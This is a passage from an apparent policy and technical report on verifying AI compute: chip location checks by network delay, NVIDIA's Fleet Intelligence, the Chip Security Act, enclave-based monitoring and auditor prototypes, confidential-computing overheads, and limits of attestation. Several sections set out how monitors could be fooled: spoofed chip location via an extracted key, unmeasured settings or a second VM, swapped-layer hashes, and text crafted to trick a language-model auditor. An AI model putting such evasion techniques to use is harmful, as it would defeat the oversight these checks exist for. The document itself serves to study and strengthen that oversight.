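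d = 100 · (t − s) kilometres

away, because the signal has to go there and back. An operator can delay an answer but can't make light travel faster, so a distant chip can't pass for a near one by being slow. Several trusted servers in different cities give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. The signature matters because without it a different computer near the server could answer in the GPU's place.

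Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed delay-based location checks for AI chips in 2024. Akkus and Rimac's certificates, described earlier, used the same principle to check a rented virtual machine's location, but with ordinary network messages rather than answers signed by the GPU.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location checks are precise to about 20 miles at best, or roughly a third of a millisecond by the formula above. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait. It would also not distinguish two neighbouring data centers. Real networks rarely run in straight lines, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is, and a checker who sets the limit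 too tightly will accuse honest owners.

A well-resourced adversary could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, according to the same article. One way would be to extract the private key from the GPU's fuses and install it in a computer near the trusted server. That computer could then sign promptly on behalf of a chip on another continent. Extracting the key would require a physical attack on the chip, and a smuggler would have the necessary access.

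### What NVIDIA has released

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software for checking a chip's location. The Standard's version of the story, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, cites unnamed sources as saying that the software would use the GPUs' confidential-computing capabilities. An NVIDIA official said the communication delay with NVIDIA's servers would indicate the location about as precisely as other internet services can. NVIDIA itself announced an optional monitoring service that customers would install themselves, with an open-source software agent on their servers.

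NVIDIA made the service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, and describes it mainly as a tool for running a data center. The agent sends temperature, power use, error and utilisation readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, which displays them for the owner. Once a day, or on request, the agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or a fail.

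In this description, NVIDIA gives a GPU's location only as a "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. It does not mention delay measurements. If the customer assigns the zones, an overseer learns where the customer says the GPUs are, along with signed proof that the GPUs are genuine. NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing also let it collect the internet address and device certificates when it provides attestation, which gives it another clue to location. But an internet address is easy to disguise, and the stated purposes of the collection are service delivery, security and troubleshooting.

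Fleet Intelligence's attestation also differs from what the December report suggested. NVIDIA says in the agent's installation instructions that it applies to systems outside confidential-computing mode and requires Blackwell or newer GPUs. An overseer could therefore get a signed identity from a GPU running ordinary unprotected work, as most GPUs are. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can join only without attestation. For them, an overseer would have to trust readings from a program on the owner's server, and an owner who controls the server can edit that program.

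NVIDIA made the tool a condition for some customers on November 30, 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out GPUs, will have to use it. NVIDIA says the tool verifies the identity and location of products for US export compliance and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it does not think software can replace visits.

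According to Voltgrid News, the announcement did not specify when the rule takes effect, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. No outside party has checked the figure of 100,000. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has not explained how it will verify location in an audit. The product may now use the delay method, but NVIDIA has not publicly confirmed this.

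Even an accurate location would not reveal who is using a GPU. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The US Commerce Department addressed this separately with rules on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026.

### What American law may require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch.

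The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The definition, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists several options, including periodic on-site audits and location checks by ping (a short message that a computer must answer). The Commerce Department would choose among them, and one would be enough. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the good point that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a site's owner could move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors arrive. Daily signed reports would leave less time between checks, but only for the chips that the owner had enrolled.

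Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the options, meaning a company's own declarations rather than signatures from a chip. The article also reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

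Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill with few changes. Both chambers still had to pass that package. As Eastland describes it, the bill calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring, so an exporter might comply without measuring ping times.

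### Monitoring software that outsiders can check

None of this shows an overseer what customers do with a model. Handing over their conversations with it would expose private messages and business secrets. A company could instead run the monitoring program in an enclave, let the overseer read its code, and release only the facts that both sides have agreed on. AIGovTool's request counter was a simple version of this.

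*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) works out the idea for chatbots. The essay comes from a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants international limits on advanced AI, and does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. It starts from existing products by Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, which run models in confidential virtual machines so users can check that the company can't read their messages. An auditor could request the same attestation and read the same code.

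The company would then add monitoring to the attested software. The program could record the computing resources each request used and regularly append a summary to a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. It could also pass every prompt through a safety filter and send suspicious ones to a second enclave for a decision. The auditor would learn that every request to that program went through the filter, and how much computing it used, without seeing any prompts. Gloria Z argues that companies have a commercial reason to build most of this anyway, because customers pay for privacy.

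The essay argues for a design and includes no prototype. It also describes ways a valid attestation could mislead the auditor. The measurement may omit a setting that changes the program's behaviour, such as one that turns the filter off. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it found that such omissions were a major source of vulnerabilities. Tinfoil addresses this by including a configuration file in the launch measurement and having the first program that runs enforce it.

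A careless hash of the model creates a similar problem. Suppose the program hashes each table of weights separately, sorts the results and hashes the sorted list, perhaps to hide the order of the layers. Swapping two layers would then produce a different model with the same final hash, without anyone breaking the hash function. Lucid's claim about which model is loaded also depends on a hash that avoids this problem.

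A more basic gap is that a server can run several confidential virtual machines, and each one's attestation covers only that machine. The company could run the monitored program in one and something else in another. Gloria Z calculates that 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU data center could reach 10^24 operations, a strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has drafted, in about 100 days. The essay therefore suggests checks on the whole chip. For example, an auditor could demand a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. If the GPU had replaced those weights with another model's, reloading them would make its answer too late.

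An open-source prototype nicknamed the "auditor in a box" goes beyond fixed monitoring code by using a language model as the auditor. The model has public weights and runs in a confidential virtual machine hosted by Tinfoil. The two parties first sign a plan that lists every step, either a prompt for a named model or a short Python program. They encrypt their data so that only the enclave can read it, and only the outputs named in the plan leave the enclave.

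In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and a fictional AI company is allowed to ask what share of them concern work. The enclave checks the question against rules both parties have signed, and would reject one about her politics. The model then sorts the conversations, and the program releases only totals, with a minimum group size of three.

A regulator could use the same system for repeated checks. An evaluator with access to a company's systems might write a test for whether a training run had used certain personal data, connect it to the company's records and leave. The enclave could send one yes-or-no answer per week, which would leak at most 52 bits a year. The evaluator would have to return from time to time to confirm that the company had not disconnected the test from its real records.

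The language model adds a weakness that an ordinary counting program doesn't have. Because its weights are public, a company could practise on a private copy until it found text that tricked the model into a favourable answer. The developers suggest letting the enclave choose at random among several models, so that the trick would have to work on all of them. They also propose letting anyone the model wrongly flags appeal by submitting further evidence to the enclave.

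The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish, but it does not yet protect anyone's data. Any visitor can sign in as either party and read what both have uploaded, and a restart may erase the plans. No hostile user has seriously tried to break its guarantees.

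## How much speed does the protected mode cost, and how many GPUs can it cover?

An overseer who requires attestation slows a developer down in two ways. The server needs about a second to produce a report and get it checked. The GPU also has to run in confidential-computing mode, which slows the work for as long as the mode is on. Published figures for this slowdown range from under 1 percent to more than half of the GPU's speed, and much of the variation comes from the software that runs the model.

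### The time an attestation takes

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, timed 100 attestations of a server with an H200 and an Intel TDX processor. The time from the request to the verifier's answer averaged 1.16 seconds. Their system also attests the individual application inside the confidential virtual machine, which added about 0.015 seconds.

These times are best read as a lower bound. The verifier ran on the same machine, so no messages crossed a network, and Intel's certificates were already stored there. The team also skipped one check of the CPU's signature, because the processor was a pre-production model, and skipped any GPU measurements the verifier did not recognise. A check that called Intel's and NVIDIA's services would take longer, though probably still only seconds.

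Even if each attestation took two seconds and left the GPU idle, an hourly check would use less than 0.06 percent of the GPU's time. A data center with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 eight-GPU servers, and they can all attest at once. The verifier is more likely to be the bottleneck. Intel warns that the nonce can expire before NVIDIA's service replies, in which case the request fails and the client must retry. NVIDIA may also throttle requests without an access key. An overseer who wanted to check every server at once would have to arrange enough verifier capacity beforehand.

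When a test runs in a fresh enclave, loading the model takes longer than attesting the machine. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model into a B300 in protected mode with the standard loader. Their own loader, which opened several encrypted channels in advance and used them at the same time, took 8.4 seconds.

### Why the protected mode is slower

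The GPU computes at nearly full speed in protected mode. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and got 99.8 percent of the unprotected speed, though a test that mainly read and wrote the GPU's own memory ran 9 percent slower. Transfers between the CPU and GPU slow down more, because the CPU has to encrypt the data and pass it through the bounce buffer. The rate from CPU to GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second on the B300 and from 55.3 to 10.0 on an H200, so the limit is similar on both generations.

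A simple model of the time a job takes is

T = C + D/B,

where C is the time the GPU spends computing, D the amount of data that crosses between CPU and GPU, and B the rate at which it crosses. Protection leaves C almost unchanged and cuts B to about a fifth. Suppose that an evaluator loads a 60-gigabyte model once and has it write answers for an hour. A second evaluator compares many saved versions of the same model, and each takes five seconds to test after it has loaded.

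| Job | Compute time | Total, protection off | Total, protection on | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, long generation | 3,600 s | 3,601.1 s | 3,605.3 s | 0.1% |
| Each version in the comparison | 5 s | 6.1 s | 10.3 s | 70% |

The text hardly matters in either case, since a token takes only a few bytes. The formula assumes the loader reaches the full rate, which the standard loader clearly did not.

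By this reasoning, any long generation should be almost free, yet most studies have measured a loss of several percent or more. The formula leaves out the fixed cost of each crossing, however small. To produce one token, the CPU may have to send the GPU a couple of hundred separate instructions, and in protected mode it encrypts each of them. A better model is therefore

T = C + N·h + D/B,

with N the number of crossings and h the fixed cost of each.

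In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured h directly on a B200. Sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 more. They also ran a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM with eight requests at once. vLLM sends about 185 instructions per step, and each step generates one new token for every request. Protection should therefore add about 2.3 milliseconds per step. The measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28.

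The added time was half the original step because the model and the batch (the requests the GPU processes together) were both small. With a larger batch, the GPU computes for longer at each step while the CPU sends about the same number of instructions, so the added time is a smaller share of the step. The added time also nearly disappears if the software records all the instructions and replays them with a single command. In a synthetic test with about 180 instructions per step, protection made the step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent them one by one, but only 4 percent longer when it sent a full recording. Similarly, in the trial of activation capture on GLM-5.1, most of the overhead came from giving up the recording.

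Protected mode can also slow down software that overlaps copying with computation. Programs such as vLLM normally copy out the results of one step while the GPU works on the next. In protected mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish, so the two no longer overlap. Yin and Wang served a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 with 128 requests at a time. Protection cut throughput from 4,522 tokens per second to 3,550, a loss of 21 percent. Turning off the overlap with a single setting raised protected throughput to 4,104. With the same setting, the unprotected server produced 4,153, so the protection itself then reduced throughput by about 1 percent.

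Asad and Grunseid found the same cause in SGLang, another program for serving models. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed on the standard version. On a version that moved the copying to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1 percent in most tests. Yin and Wang estimated the fixed overhead of a fresh copy into the GPU at about 330 microseconds, far more than the 12 microseconds Asad and Grunseid measured for an instruction, but Yin and Wang inferred their figure from CPU-side timings, and the two operations differ.

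### Why the published figures disagree

Early benchmarks were encouraging. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three models on an H100 and an H200 with vLLM. The 2024 pilot took its figure of less than 5 percent from an earlier edition of this study. With one request at a time, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.9 percent of its speed on the H100 and 8.8 percent on the H200. The wait for the first token grew by about a fifth, or roughly five milliseconds.

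A 70-billion-parameter model lost almost no speed in protected mode on the H100, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the overhead shrinks as models grow. But they had compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second. When each token takes 0.4 seconds, a delay of a few milliseconds makes little difference. The small slowdown may be due as much to slow software as to the model's size.

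Three other studies on Hopper GPUs followed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports small speed losses for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 in Azure, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. Schambach and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model as Zhu and colleagues, also on an H200, and found a much larger loss. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, sent requests at a steady rate to a server in Google's cloud.

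The papers calculate the percentage loss in different ways. Zhu and colleagues divide the loss by the unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues divide it by the protected speed, so the fall from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second that they report as "17.7%" for Mistral-7B is 15 percent of the unprotected speed. Schambach and colleagues seem to do the same as Wang and colleagues, since their throughput gap for the largest batch, 35.0 percent, nearly equals the rise in the time between tokens, 35.2 percent. The table gives all the losses as percentages of the unprotected speed.

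| Study | GPU | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 request at a time | 9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama 2 7B | larger batches and prompts | 7.5% falling to 4.4% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | batches of 1 to 64 | 39% falling to 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% |
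| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 8-bit | long generation, standard settings | 25% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 requests at once, tuned software | about 3% |

The gap between 9 and 39 percent for the same model on the same type of GPU has plausible causes. Schambach and colleagues used NVIDIA's optimised engine, TensorRT-LLM, with 8-bit weights. A faster engine shortens C, so the fixed overhead N·h becomes a larger share of the total. Their unprotected baseline also ran in an ordinary virtual machine, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe switching only the GPU's mode on and off, so the 39 percent figure probably includes the CPU enclave's overhead as well.

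Faster hardware, like a faster engine, increases the relative slowdown. Yin and Wang found that a set-up which lost about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 lost about 26 percent on the much faster B300. The comparison isn't exact because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. But the crossings have hardly sped up between the H200 and the B300, so each new generation of GPUs is likely to lose a larger share of its speed until servers adopt a faster path.

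Answer length also matters, at least when several GPUs share a model. With 32 requests at once, Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU set-up lost 14 percent of its speed with 256-token answers and 1 percent with 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read the prompt, and a longer answer spreads this delay over more tokens. The same model on four GPUs lost only about 1.5 percent and still delivered 94 percent of the eight-GPU speed, because fewer GPUs had to exchange data.

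Yin and Wang's server lost only 1 percent of its speed in protected mode when requests arrived slowly enough to leave it partly idle. But a small model that had to keep reloading saved text from the CPU's memory took 131 percent longer to produce its first token, and one configuration that handled a single request at a time ran at well under half its unprotected speed.

Some of the disagreement may also be measurement error. Asad and Grunseid once recorded a 16 percent loss on a job that really loses 2 percent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a faulty state. They restarted the machine before every later run. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most tests on it once, so small differences in their results mean little. Yin works at Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Both are confidential-computing companies, which gives them a reason to look for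 low losses, but they also published the high losses and explained how to reproduce the low ones.

### Which figure an overseer should use

Almost any of these slowdowns would be acceptable for a one-off safety test. If an hour-long test lost 39 percent of its speed, it would take about an hour and forty minutes, and the extra rental would cost very little compared with the time people spend reviewing code. Short multiple-choice answers have the highest overhead, but they also take the least compute to produce. For a test that captures activations, the figure to use is about 33 percent, from the GLM-5.1 trial.

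Permanent monitoring of a chatbot, as Gloria Z proposes, is more sensitive to lost speed. To keep the same output, a company with 10,000 GPUs would need about 310 more at a 3 percent loss and about 1,760 more at 15 percent. At roughly $30,000 each, the H100 price in *Confidential LLM Inference*, the extra GPUs would cost about $9 million in the first case and $53 million in the second. A large developer could probably reach the lower figure by tuning its software, but a smaller company that uses standard software should expect the higher one or worse.

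Such a company would also have to plan for busy periods. Wang and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous requests until each server reached its limit. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the limit was 32 requests for the protected server and about 40 for the unprotected one. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected server, where requests had begun to queue, and 2.9 seconds on the unprotected one. The team advises reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity for similar servers and then testing with the company's own traffic.

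The slowdown also makes it harder to infer operations from power, as Lucid Computing plans to do. In Asad and Grunseid's test on standard software, the protected GPU drew 543 watts and produced 6,805 tokens per second, while the unprotected one drew 687 watts and produced 11,137. The protected GPU used about 29 percent more energy per token because it spent more time waiting. An overseer who had calibrated the meter on unprotected GPUs would overestimate its work by about 29 percent, roughly three times the error that Lucid allows. In a different set-up, with a model that never used the overlap, the energy per token was the same in both modes, so the overseer would have to calibrate for the software as well as the mode.

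### Training

Most proposed rules on computing concern training, where GPUs exchange much more data. GPUs training one model together have to combine results at every step, and in protected mode they encrypt everything they send each other. D in the formula then includes this traffic, for which B is the speed of the links between GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200s. Encryption reduces the bandwidth of the links between these GPUs by about 10 to 18 percent, depending on how the software uses them, and makes a very short message take about four times as long.

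| Model | Number format | Step, protection off | Step, protection on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| about 43 billion, divided into experts | not stated | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Software can't remove this overhead as easily as the overhead of single instructions, because the GPUs need the data.

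An older study gives far worse numbers, which still circulate. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the common training method in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on its own examples and then averages its gradients with the others. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, each GPU performs 4(n − 1) encryption, decryption or authentication operations per round of averaging. GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 rounds per training step, so with four GPUs each one performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step, compared with 60 for a small image classifier.

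On four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long in protected mode as without it, on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL rose to almost 82 times. Packing the gradients into fewer, larger groups cut GPT-2-XL's four-GPU slowdown to about 3 times.

Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption, however, because NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported protected training across several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption programs to run on the GPUs, where authentication is especially slow because much of it has to happen in sequence. On one H100, the imitation came within 16 percent of the real protected mode, but that comparison could not test the exchange of gradients between GPUs. For GPT-2-XL, they also gave each GPU only one example per step, so there was very little computing relative to the traffic. Blackwell's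 built-in encryption makes the factors of 8 and 40 obsolete as estimates for current hardware, but the lesson about fewer and larger transfers probably still holds.

The 10 to 13 percent figure is the better guide for now, but it comes from one company's server. Asad and Grunseid also split each model across the GPUs instead of copying it to all of them, so nobody has yet repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment with the real encryption. With this overhead, a fine-tuning job that fits on one server would take about one extra hour for every eight to ten hours it takes without the protected mode.

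### From one GPU to eight

Several sources still describe confidential computing as limited to one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not support more. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes combining several protected H100s as slow, because the NVLink connections between them are unencrypted and traffic has to go through the CPU to stay protected.

For Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a setting called Protected PCIe, which gives all the GPUs on a server to one customer and treats the links between them as private. This avoids the detour through the CPU, but the links stay unencrypted, so their protection depends on nobody tapping them. The GLM-5.1 trial ran a very large model in protected mode on eight H200s, which are Hopper GPUs, with an overhead of 6.7 percent in normal operation.

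Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, so several customers can share a server. The host divides a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs and assigns each group to a confidential virtual machine. Yin and Wang started two groups of two at the same time, and each virtual machine could see only its own pair. Data moved between the two GPUs of a pair at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times the rate from CPU to GPU, but they didn't measure the same link without encryption. A group of four started correctly, but they ran no workload on it, and a fault in the host's software stopped their eight-GPU test. Asad and Grunseid's later runs on the B200 provide some of the missing eight-GPU results.

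One request to Intel's service can cover all eight GPUs, and it returns a single overall pass or fail with details for each chip. Intel lists the H100 and the B200 as validated for this. An overseer could accept a server based on the overall result and check the details for each chip only after a fail.

On a B300 server, a host program called Fabric Manager sets which GPUs belong to a group and how the switches route traffic between them. Yin and Wang point out that the customer can check each GPU and see that the links appear healthy, but can't get signed evidence of Fabric Manager's code or its routes. They suggest running the program in its own enclave and having it sign the routes.

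### Between servers

There is much less evidence about performance beyond one server. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory without involving the CPU. Protected mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU and then to the other GPU, with encryption along the way. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a measurement of 3 gigabytes per second by this route, compared with 40 for an unprotected connection. Encrypting the network with IPsec, a standard protocol, can add up to 90 percent overhead.

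Suppose a server takes 10 seconds to compute a training step and then has to send 140 gigabytes of gradients, the amount a 70-billion-parameter model produces at 16 bits per number. By the formula, the whole step takes 13.5 seconds at 40 gigabytes per second and nearly 57 seconds at 3 gigabytes per second. Developers could reduce the overhead by sending gradients while the GPUs are still computing, or by exchanging them less often, but it would still be far larger than the 13 percent on a single server.

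This estimate is calculated from a cited bandwidth because none of these studies trained a model across protected servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers. Lee and colleagues tested no more than eight GPUs, but they expected encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond that. Serving is also affected, because some large services process prompts on one server, generate answers on another, and depend on fast transfers between the two.

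TDISP, an industry standard, would let a confidential virtual machine trust a GPU or network card directly, which would remove the need for the bounce buffer. NVIDIA designed Blackwell GPUs for such a direct encrypted path, but Schambach and colleagues write that the company does not yet support one on its confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid likewise report that the necessary hardware and driver support is not yet shipping for a system like their B200 server. Nobody has published results from a training run across protected servers, so an overseer who wants evidence from a run on thousands of GPUs has no measured estimate of how much the protected mode would slow it.

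## How far can an overseer rely on attestation from a machine it does not hold?

The slowdown is worth accepting only if the evidence is reliable when the machine's owner is under suspicion. NVIDIA designed the protected mode for cloud customers, and NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes confidential computing as a way to protect AI datasets in the cloud from malware and data theft.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) recommends enclaves for computing on strangers' machines because the protection works even when the system software is untrustworthy. But a stranger who owns a server can also physically open it. An older study of scientific computing, *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020), counted simple physical attacks as a threat but set aside slower ones, such as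 removing soldered chips, because video cameras could watch the machines. Cameras would give an overseer less assurance, because a developer under suspicion would own them too.

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), an industry document, security is only as strong as the layers below it. The lowest layer is the physical chip, which here is in the suspect's building. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wrote its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) partly to explain the risks that remain, even for ordinary customers, when a provider has followed all of the agency's guidelines.

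How much this matters depends on the owner. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. A company that breaks a domestic rule has to worry about whistleblowers, so they expect only a few trusted employees to take part. If inspectors visit at random, the company can tamper with only a few chips, perhaps few enough to report as lost. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on cars that cheated in emissions tests. (Outside researchers exposed that scheme by measuring exhaust on the road, which is a reason not to count on whistleblowers alone.)

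A state could assign hundreds of specialists to breaking into the chips, and it may have helped to design or make them. If it broke a treaty openly, it could assign thousands of specialists and would no longer have to hide anything. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one device, whereas a large secret training run requires breaking into thousands.

### What a relying party has to trust

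| Who the relying party trusts | What could go wrong | What an outsider could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip makers | They, or someone with their keys, sign a false report | Very little, except compare machines from different makers |
| The verifier service | It passes a machine that should have failed | Check the evidence directly against the makers' certificates |
| The cloud company | Its startup firmware has a hidden function | Read the source code, if the company publishes it |
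| The authors and reviewers of the code | The program does something the reviewers missed | Read it again, rebuild it and compare hashes |
| Whoever holds the building | Someone alters the hardware | Inspect the site |

In the Gemini tests, Google had a part in every row except the first.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, independently reviews the first three rows. CENSUS tested CPU and GPU attestation together on an early-access server in Google's cloud with an Intel TDX processor and an H100.

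CENSUS built its own system image, calculated in advance what one of the CPU's measurement registers should contain, and got an exact match. It also used public source code to rebuild the Intel program that signs the CPU's report, and the result had the expected hash. At the time, no such procedure existed for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential virtual machines, so an outsider could read the module's hash but not confirm which source code had produced it. Google offered a way to verify the finished file of its startup firmware but did not publish the source.

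Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's signing key, so it could sign a doctored report whose certificate chain would still check out. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and it hardly matters for a hospital.

A client can check a TDX report on its own with Intel's public certificates, or send it to Intel's Trust Authority and get back a signed verdict. The second way is easier, but the client still has to compare the verdict with the original report, or it is trusting a web service instead of the chip. CENSUS reported a bug in this area to Intel and considered it an accident, but also evidence that the risk is real.

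CENSUS also found that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the set-up of the encrypted session between CPU and GPU, so something on the CPU's side has to measure the driver. Intel's composite attestation should bring the two sides together, but it did not yet work on Google's cloud, and CENSUS had to join them by hand:

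1. The client sends a nonce. The server creates a new certificate for encrypted connections.
2. The CPU signs a report that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash. The client checks both, along with the measurements of the software.
3. The client reconnects, confirms that the server presents the same certificate, and asks for the GPU's evidence.
4. The server generates a second nonce, runs the GPU attestation and returns NVIDIA's token.

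In step 4 the server chooses the nonce, so the client relies on the software it checked in step 2 to request a fresh report. That is reasonable only if the measurement covers everything that affects the software.

### What WhatsApp's measurement left out

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, wanted to offer AI summaries of private messages without being able to read them. It built a service on AMD's enclaves and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and had it audited before launch by an outside firm. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Four show how a valid attestation can support a false conclusion:

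- The system loaded some settings after the measurement. A Meta insider could have used them to run extra code, and the attestation would still have passed.
- The measurement left out the tables that describe the server's hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have invented devices with access to protected memory.
- The client believed the patch level that AMD's firmware reported about itself, instead of checking it against AMD's signed certificate. Outdated firmware could have posed as current.
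- The report contained no random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely.

The first two flaws have the same cause. A measurement proves nothing about data the machine reads that was not included in it. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every input or treat it as hostile. It attributes the flaws to mistakes in implementation rather than to the enclave idea, and expects other teams to repeat them. Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed.

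Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was right. Likewise, if an enclave only reads a developer's list of its training jobs, attestation can't show that the list is accurate.

Meta wanted to close the gaps in what the measurement covers, but a developer trying to evade a rule would have a reason to leave one open, and it would look like an honest mistake if a reviewer found it. An overseer could ask for a list of everything the machine reads at startup and afterwards, marked to show whether the measurement covers each item. Trail of Bits also recommends testing what happens when a component misbehaves, as Lucid Computing's planned red team would do.

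Researchers have published physical attacks that undermine the guarantees of both AMD's and Intel's enclaves. Meta added controls on which processors its system would trust. An overseer could also keep a list of trusted processors, but it would help little if the suspect held those processors.

### Existing enclaves with site inspections

A domestic regulator could still reasonably start with the GPUs already in data centers. Intel and NVIDIA gain little by lying for a customer, and a company that deceives the regulator risks fines and prosecution. Attestation would establish what software thousands of servers are running, which inspectors do badly, and inspectors would check whether anyone had altered the hardware. To cheat, a company would have to modify its machines and get past an unpredictable inspection. The protection slows well-tuned software by a few percent.

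Inspection is the weak point, because technicians open servers all the time and an opened case is therefore no sign of cheating. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Inspectors would need seals, a repair log and fresh attestation after each repair, and none of the prototypes has tried this combination.

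I expect this arrangement to work best for claims that a company could falsify only by altering many chips, such as having kept to a limit on a very large training run. It is weaker where the company needs to alter only one machine, for example to steal an evaluator's secret questions.

Between rival states, the problem depends on which one is the overseer. An American overseer of a Chinese data center might trust NVIDIA's keys but would have to worry about what Chinese specialists had done to the chips. A Chinese overseer of an American data center would have the additional problem that Intel and NVIDIA are American companies. Naci Cankaya of MIRI, in the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rivals would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. Inspections could reduce the American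 overseer's problem, but they would not reveal a false signature made with a genuine key.

### A separate processor in a sealed case

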